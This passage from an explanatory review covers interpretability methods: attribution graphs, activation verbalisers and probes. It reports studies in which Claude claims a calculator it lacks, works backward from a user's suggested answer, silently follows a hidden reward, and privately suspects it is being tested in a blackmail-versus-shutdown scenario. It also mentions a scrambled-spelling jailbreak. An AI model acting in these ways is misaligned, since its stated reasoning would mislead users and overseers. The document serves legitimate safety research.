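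Tracing starts by replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder. This substitute model is only roughly accurate, because each layer's errors feed into the next. For a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They made the test fairly hard by keeping only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

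Next, the researchers freeze the attention patterns, so each head keeps the weights it gave to each token in the original run. They also freeze the divisors in the model's rescaling steps. The direct effects of features on one another are then linear, so their contributions add up.

Researchers then add an error node at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These nodes guarantee that the substitute model matches the original exactly on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

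The fourth step is to compute the contributions, using the formula above extended to include routes through the frozen attention heads. For example, a "Texas" feature with a score of 3 might receive 2 from "Dallas", 0.4 from "state" and 0.6 from an error node (invented figures). Nobody can interpret the error node's contribution or trace it further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They first convert each node's inputs to shares that sum to 1, ignoring signs, and put these in a matrix A. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", that path carries 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Adding up paths of every length gives each node's total influence:

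B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Keeping only the most influential nodes typically removes about nine-tenths of all nodes and leaves 20% less of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand. For this prompt, one feature they grouped under "Texas" was mainly active on text about the state's laws and government.

The last step is to test the resulting explanation on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that Claude uses "Texas" as a middle step. The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin",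 so Claude used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is the best-documented example because researchers can check a feature on every relevant problem. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how strongly each feature active on the equals sign responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths.

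One path estimates the approximate size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

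Each path has a middle step because a feature can't recognise a sum directly. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" had a positive score on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two scores would add up to the same total as its scores on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four numbers. At least one of the wrong sums would therefore also get a positive score. Features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, avoid this problem by acting as entries in an addition table.

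Interventions largely confirmed the two paths. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the path for size stayed mostly intact, but Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. The account isn't exact, because reversing the features for 9 gave 91, when the same logic would give 92.

When asked how it did this calculation, Claude described carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer it gave in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method it described. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

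The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. An explanation that predicts behaviour in such a different setting is much more convincing than one that fits a single prompt.

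Even so, the researchers at first mislabelled some of these features. Judging only by passages of text, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They found the error by checking the feature against every possible sum. They expect labels to be less accurate for features about refusals, where no such check is possible.

### Comparing written reasoning with the computation

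The experiments with planted hints showed that models leave influences out of their written reasoning, but they didn't show how the models reached their answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced three calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out.

In the first example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its written steps implied, so the reasoning was faithful in this case.

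In the second, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that Claude was bluffing. This conclusion is less secure than the first because the graph is incomplete, so Claude may have done something that the transcoder didn't capture.

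In the third, Claude had to compute the same cosine and then multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the user's 4 and the 5 from the multiplication both fed into Claude's value for the cosine, 0.8. Claude had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a calculation of the cosine.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested answer in the cosine problem, but always found the right answer in the square-root problem. This second test only requires changing the prompt and would have been convincing without a transcoder, but the graph also showed the division by 5.

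The graph didn't show why Claude relied on the user's answer, because that depends on attention. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, which made their job easier than that of an auditor who doesn't suspect anything.

### Tracing words the model hasn't written yet

Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led Claude to write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting a new planned word at the line break made the next line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, either because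 Claude doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same ability in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). Being able to predict the word from the activations isn't enough, because that would also be possible for a model that always writes the same word without planning.

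In their simplest test, models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an", a model has to anticipate a word like "accountant". The largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the large model's graphs, features for "accountant" fed into features for the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed to choose it.

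Alternatively, the direction for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker, so the intermediate features seem to matter.

When writing rhyming couplets, the Qwen models planned much less than Claude appeared to. Changing the features for a rhyme made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line fit it no better than before, which suggests little backward planning. The mechanism Lindsey and colleagues found therefore can't be assumed to explain how language models in general write poetry.

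### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those describe only a small part of what the model did.

The largest gap is attention. A graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude correctly chose B. The graph showed that the "B" came from the label of the correct option, but not how Claude had recognised that option as correct.

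Freezing attention can even reverse the result of an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricked Claude into starting to answer a dangerous request, before it stopped at the end of a sentence and refused. When they suppressed features that mark the start of a new sentence, Claude mostly refused straight away if attention was frozen, but went on complying if attention was free to change. A researcher who ran only the frozen-attention version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what those features do.

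Another gap comes from error nodes, which represent the computation a transcoder fails to reproduce. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. Attacks often use such unusual prompts, so the weakness is a problem for safety work. The gap can also be large on ordinary inputs. In the graphs that Mazur and colleagues built for image features, identified features accounted for 46% of the total and error nodes for 30%.

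Graphs normally include only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why Claude confidently invents a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to think of that comparison themselves.

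### Reaching the same output by a different route

A transcoder with no reconstruction error could still misrepresent how the MLP computes its output. Training rewards the transcoder for matching that output with few active features, but the MLP may not compute it in the way that uses the fewest features.

The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, gives an example using absolute values. A network can compute the absolute value of each number x in its input with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the input (3, −2) occurs very often in the training data. The network handles it with two active neurons, at strengths 3 and 2. A transcoder could copy this method, but it could also learn a single feature that activates on this particular input and writes (3, 2). If each feature's output direction has length 1, the copied method has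 a sparsity penalty of 3 + 2 = 5, and the memorised answer has a penalty of √13, or about 3.6. Since both give the correct output, training favours memorisation because its penalty is lower.

Cross-layer transcoders can also mislead because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model that computes logical functions by a known series of steps. The transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In preliminary evidence from real language models, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers, while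 the cross-layer version did not show this at all. The shorter paths that make cross-layer graphs easier to read may therefore be partly an artefact.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions on the model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. They also made the same changes in the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The effects diverged more with each further layer, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

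A successful intervention doesn't always confirm the graph either. The researchers usually hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, which can differ from what the graph predicts.

### Many transcoder features are close to single neurons

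In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) reported that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. Researchers had adopted learned features because individual neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. The study examined 13 open transcoders and counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if it read and wrote in nearly the same directions as one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these features accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, but they were much rarer in early layers.

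Neuron features also seem to be the most trustworthy. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test that Paulo and Belrose applied to SAEs, training pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. Two transcoders with a million features each shared only about 22,000, and roughly half of those were neuron features. They also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone did just as well, while the other features scored only about 0.05.

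Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched those neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Transcoders have given their clearest results on addition. If Claude resembles Llama in this respect, which nobody has shown, researchers might have found much of the same mechanism by looking at Claude's neurons.

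Transcoders still have some advantages. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never were. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features only when strongly active, and their weaker activity remains a mixture. But Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure the model uses the extra concepts transcoders find. Their main results cover ordinary transcoders on models of up to 27 billion parameters, and they looked only briefly at the cross-layer kind used for Claude.

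### Do graphs help to change behaviour?

Mazur and colleagues tested whether a graph leads to better interventions than simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph for the feature representing red areas of the image, features on the words "stop sign" pushed towards red and outweighed those for "white". Suppressing only the red feature corrected a minority of images, but also suppressing three associated features from the graph corrected at least 26 out of 30 images for each of three prompts.

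The second intervention changed more features, which could by itself explain why it worked better. So the researchers ran a fairer comparison on eight prompts. Each time, they suppressed the red feature and three others, varying only how they chose the three. A person who didn't know which method had produced each image judged the results.

| How the researchers chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
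|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only, no extra features | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the words of the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Taken from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead in colour over the next-best method isn't statistically significant, but using the graph ruined fewer images. The next-best method needs only an SAE, so the graph brought a real but modest improvement here.

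### Suitable uses and the work involved

Transcoders are best suited to studying one behaviour on one prompt in depth, especially when researchers want testable ideas about the mechanism. That makes them useful for science and some debugging. They are a poor fit for live monitoring because a graph takes too long to build and interpret. They also can't show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance of missing the relevant computation.

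A graph usually explains one token, which limits its use in investigating incidents. Explaining any single token may not explain why an agent deleted a database, for example. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction that represents a broader action, such as refusing, but note that few researchers have tried this.

Training the transcoder takes a lot of computation for a large model but has to be done only once. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can then spot the key mechanisms in a successful graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, with interventions taking more time. These figures exclude the prompts for which the method failed. For their image study, Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built roughly 150 graphs, each of which could take 40 minutes on a high-end processor.

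Automation is reducing the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups the features in a graph and writes a description of each group. Its developers ran it on a set of questions like the one about Dallas. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of models, lists several teams that have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Hanna and Ameisen say their Qwen experiments need about one day on a single top-end processor and three terabytes of storage. But few open transcoders exist for large models, so most outside researchers can trace only models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

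## Can a model's internal state be translated into plain language?

Attribution graphs are slow to interpret, and a probe detects only the concept it was built for. Activation verbalisers are the newest candidates for a general method because they could avoid both problems. A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words, so anyone can read the result and nobody has to name a concept in advance. The descriptions contain real information about the other model's internal state, sometimes including things that model never wrote, but they also contain so many false statements that a reader can't trust any single sentence on its own.

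### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation v from the model under study, rescale it, and add it to the oracle's own vector h in an early layer:

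h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector is always as long as h. The oracle then processes the result like any other text.

Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Some were questions about how a model had been told to behave in a conversation, such as acting like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about texts that already had labels. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation. They hoped the oracle would learn a general skill from these simple tasks.

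To test this, the researchers used models that give hints about a secret word but never write it. The word wasn't in the prompt either, so the oracle had to get it from the activations. The oracle was right 21% of the time across 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each with a different secret word. Without activations, it could have averaged at most 5%.

These oracles were trained from the original models, which had not yet been given a secret. Auditors of a commercial model may not have a clean copy. When other researchers trained oracles from models that already had an implanted quirk, the oracles rarely identified it.

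Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that their oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a confidence score that could flag these errors. They ran the secret-word test 6,000 times per method on each of four oracles. AUROC here measures how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones.

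| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence score that the oracle writes is useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among its answers is a much better guide. When the secret word was "blue", the oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. Comparing the possible words works best, but it requires a list of them, which someone looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have.

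### From activation to text and back

Oracles can train only on questions that researchers already know how to answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this restriction at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

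loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. To give it a warm start, the researchers cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

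The verbaliser then trains with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. If three descriptions give errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the last is better than average, so training makes descriptions like it more likely. The reconstructor also trains on the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

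The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

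Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but also included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the verbaliser's descriptions, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers far more often, and steering with random directions had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something Claude was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model.

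### Measuring suspicion that Claude didn't express

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Chain-of-thought monitoring can detect this evaluation awareness only if the model writes about it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

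Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is by sampling 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and having the verbaliser describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript was flagged if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge 97% of the time.

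Nobody can observe whether Claude really suspected a test. The researchers instead made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion, and checked whether the measure followed:

- **Tests and real use.** The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never expressed any suspicion. As a control, the researchers used 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
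- **Steering.** Adding a direction associated with being tested increased the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and subtracting the direction reduced it.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

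Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the method flagged 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Two of the three comparisons changed the text that Claude received, so a verbaliser that only recognised test-like text would produce similar results. One description that counted as evidence of awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", but recognising a format isn't obviously the same as suspecting a test. The steering result is harder to explain this way because the prompts stayed the same. It shows that the verbaliser responds to a direction associated with testing, but it doesn't show that Claude's behaviour depended on that direction without steering.

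The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If every SWE-bench transcript were equally likely to be flagged and the tokens were independent, sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate from 26% to about 45%. In the blackmail test, the method detected less awareness than Claude expressed in writing, partly because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

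Asking Claude whether a transcript came from a test would be simpler than using a verbaliser, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Claude might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. They expect a verbaliser to have less opportunity to make new inferences because it sees only a single activation, though they call this speculation.

### False details in true themes

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false claims stated as fact. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from the Opus 4.6 descriptions and check them against the text. About 64% of claims about general themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details.

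Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant with further training, although this difference might be expected to reduce it.

This kind of check works only for claims about the input. A reader can search the prompt for an alleged quotation, but has no comparable text for checking a claim that Claude suspected a test. Claude's thoughts might be easier or harder to describe than its input, so the error rate for claims about the input is a poor guide to the error rate for claims about its thoughts. A claim that recurs may not be much more reliable, because a verbaliser could repeat the same mistake at every token. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for recurring themes and then seek independent evidence,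 as they did when Claude switched languages or misreported a tool's result.

### When a false description gives a good reconstruction

Later experiments suggest that training can make confabulation worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved in NLAs trained on three open models. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of claims. This measure is strict because it counts an accurate report of an unstated thought as unsupported. But many of the errors were inventions. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

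All three invented surnames contain "ell", as the real one does, so they may still have helped the reconstructor. The descriptions were informative, since a language model given only a description could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, and that a false description can do that. For example, "the man in the blue coat" can lead someone to the right person even if the coat is black.

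An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows how weakly an NLA's FVE can depend on whether its statements are true. Researchers had Claude write warm-start summaries in which every statement was meant to be false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal warm start, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal NLA also did poorly, with 92.4% of its statements implausible, up from 79% before reinforcement learning.

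The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of this. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. In another version, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, and training removed it within 100 steps. Training apparently removes text that carries no information about the activation but leaves false text in place. The Opus 4.6 verbaliser is considerably more accurate than these small verbalisers, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to it.

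A true statement may also fail to improve reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows it to left or right. The possible directions average to zero with or without the description, so the reconstructor can't make a better single guess. If the activation and the guess both have length 1, the expected squared error is 2 in either case.

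To address this, Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and train it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from "right" or "up", the description helps by ruling out "up". On the three models, this version kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of confabulation. Lek and colleagues point out that it can still reward false text.

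### Reading the activation or guessing the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that led to it, so a verbaliser might work out roughly what the text was and reason from there, without describing anything the model was doing. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar autoencoder, discusses this problem in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. In one example, a word problem was about Alice giving away apples, but the description said Sarah was giving away marbles. Chalnev warns that a verbaliser could also solve a maths problem itself while describing an activation, so a reader couldn't tell whether the original model had reached the answer.

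Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether oracles read a model's internal state in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing, and found 54 passages of reasoning that fitted both versions word for word. An oracle that read the model's state should have distinguished the two versions, but it classified them the same way in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another test, 49% of its answers were too vague or generic to be much use.

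Jakkli and colleagues did find some signs that the oracle was reading more than the text. When they steered the model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closest to answering this question for NLAs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an essay writer's native language, a book's period, and a blogger's age. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen had but couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model wouldn't have needed the activations.

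Other simple alternatives are hard to beat. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text matched or beat verbalisers at extracting facts from it. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built an agent that searches a database for similar activations and the texts they came from. It matched or beat an oracle on several tasks. They compare trained tools to a "lossy database" of their training data. Verbalisers may still find information that these alternatives miss, but success on such tasks can't show that they do.

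Descriptions also rarely explain why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected cases in which editing a prompt changed a model's behaviour. A language model searched the NLA descriptions for explicit statements of the cause and found one in only 0.6% of these cases. Although the output of verbalisers reads like an explanation of mechanism, researchers mostly use them, like probes and SAEs, to detect whether a concept is present.

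### Making the descriptions more accurate and cheaper

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training, in which a language-model judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward covers only claims that someone can check, so claims about the model's thinking may not have become more accurate.

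Training for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became worse at indicating how Qwen might have solved a maths problem. A developer who used the FVE to decide when to stop training could therefore get a worse auditing tool.

The computation required limits how much of a transcript anyone can examine. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the warm start. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

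Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging helped reveal when Qwen had invented a result, because signs of the invention were spread throughout the false passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply and the averaging diluted them.

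## Which method does best when several are given the same task?

No method does best in every comparison, and several of the top performers aren't interpretability tools. Ordinary probes are usually best at detecting a concept that researchers can name, while a plain instruction in the prompt is the best way to change what a model writes. Internal tools have helped auditors find secrets trained into a model, but they added nothing when an AI agent had to predict how a model's ordinary behaviour would change. Researchers have rarely included transcoders in these comparisons, probably because their graphs take so long to interpret.

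### Detecting a concept with a name

An SAE's features ought to make probes easier to train. If one feature already represents basketball, a probe for basketball players has little left to learn, which should help most when examples are scarce or badly labelled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. For each SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the activation itself.

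Training many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test data makes SAEs look good partly by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose a method before testing, as a practitioner must. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on a separate set of examples, then measured it on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. Including them didn't raise the average when data were scarce or one class was rare. When some of the labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary linear probe in a direct comparison.

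SAE probes also often did worse on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The feature did not activate at all on the French phrase, and a user could not have predicted this from its label, "mentions of living rooms".

Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that drew on every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues show that such an advantage can come largely from limiting the ordinary probes to the last token. SAE probes won 2.2% of comparisons when both kinds used only the last token. They won 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole text, and 8.7% when both kinds could.

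Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a task closer to real monitoring. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations still worked almost perfectly. Probes on a small set of SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

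Peng and colleagues suggest that these results occur because a probe on the raw activation can use all the information in it. An SAE computes its features from the same activation, so the features can't contain any information the activation lacks, and they lose whatever the SAE fails to reproduce.

Some users may still accept lower accuracy for a probe they can inspect. Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, make this case in *Beyond the Black Box*. Before each step of an agent's task, their monitors estimate whether the agent needs an outside tool and how risky its next action is. The raw probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed 81.8% of the time for the open model GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 75.3% for the SAE probe. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 81.0% and 71.4%. On a second benchmark that neither probe was trained on, the raw probe did better for Gemma (81.9%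 to 77.7%) and the SAE probe did better for GPT-OSS (87.6% to 84.7%).

They prefer the SAE version for audits because an operator can see which features contributed to a warning, but it's doubtful that the operator would learn much. The top features for needing a tool had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which hardly explain the decision. The features for risk make more sense, since several concern passwords and accounts. But the researchers had defined risk by keywords, and their high-risk tools include ones named "modifypassword" and "deleteaccount". The SAE probe's accuracy on risk for GPT-OSS was 90.3%, only slightly above the 88.8% it would have scored by rating every action as low-risk.

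Probes and SAEs may share a weakness that none of these tests could reveal. Suppose a deception probe is trained on texts where every deceptive text is about finance alone and every honest text is about both finance and medicine. The probe can separate them by treating the absence of medicine as a sign of deception. It would then misclassify a deceptive text about medicine, even though its training data included both deception and medicine.

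In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested such new combinations on artificial activations with known concept directions. Superposition makes the problem harder, because a straight dividing line between concepts can become curved when the network squeezes them into fewer dimensions. A typical model has around 4,000 dimensions. By the researchers' rough estimate, a model that stores a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, needs about 20,000 dimensions for linear methods to recover them, but only about 920 for the best nonlinear methods.

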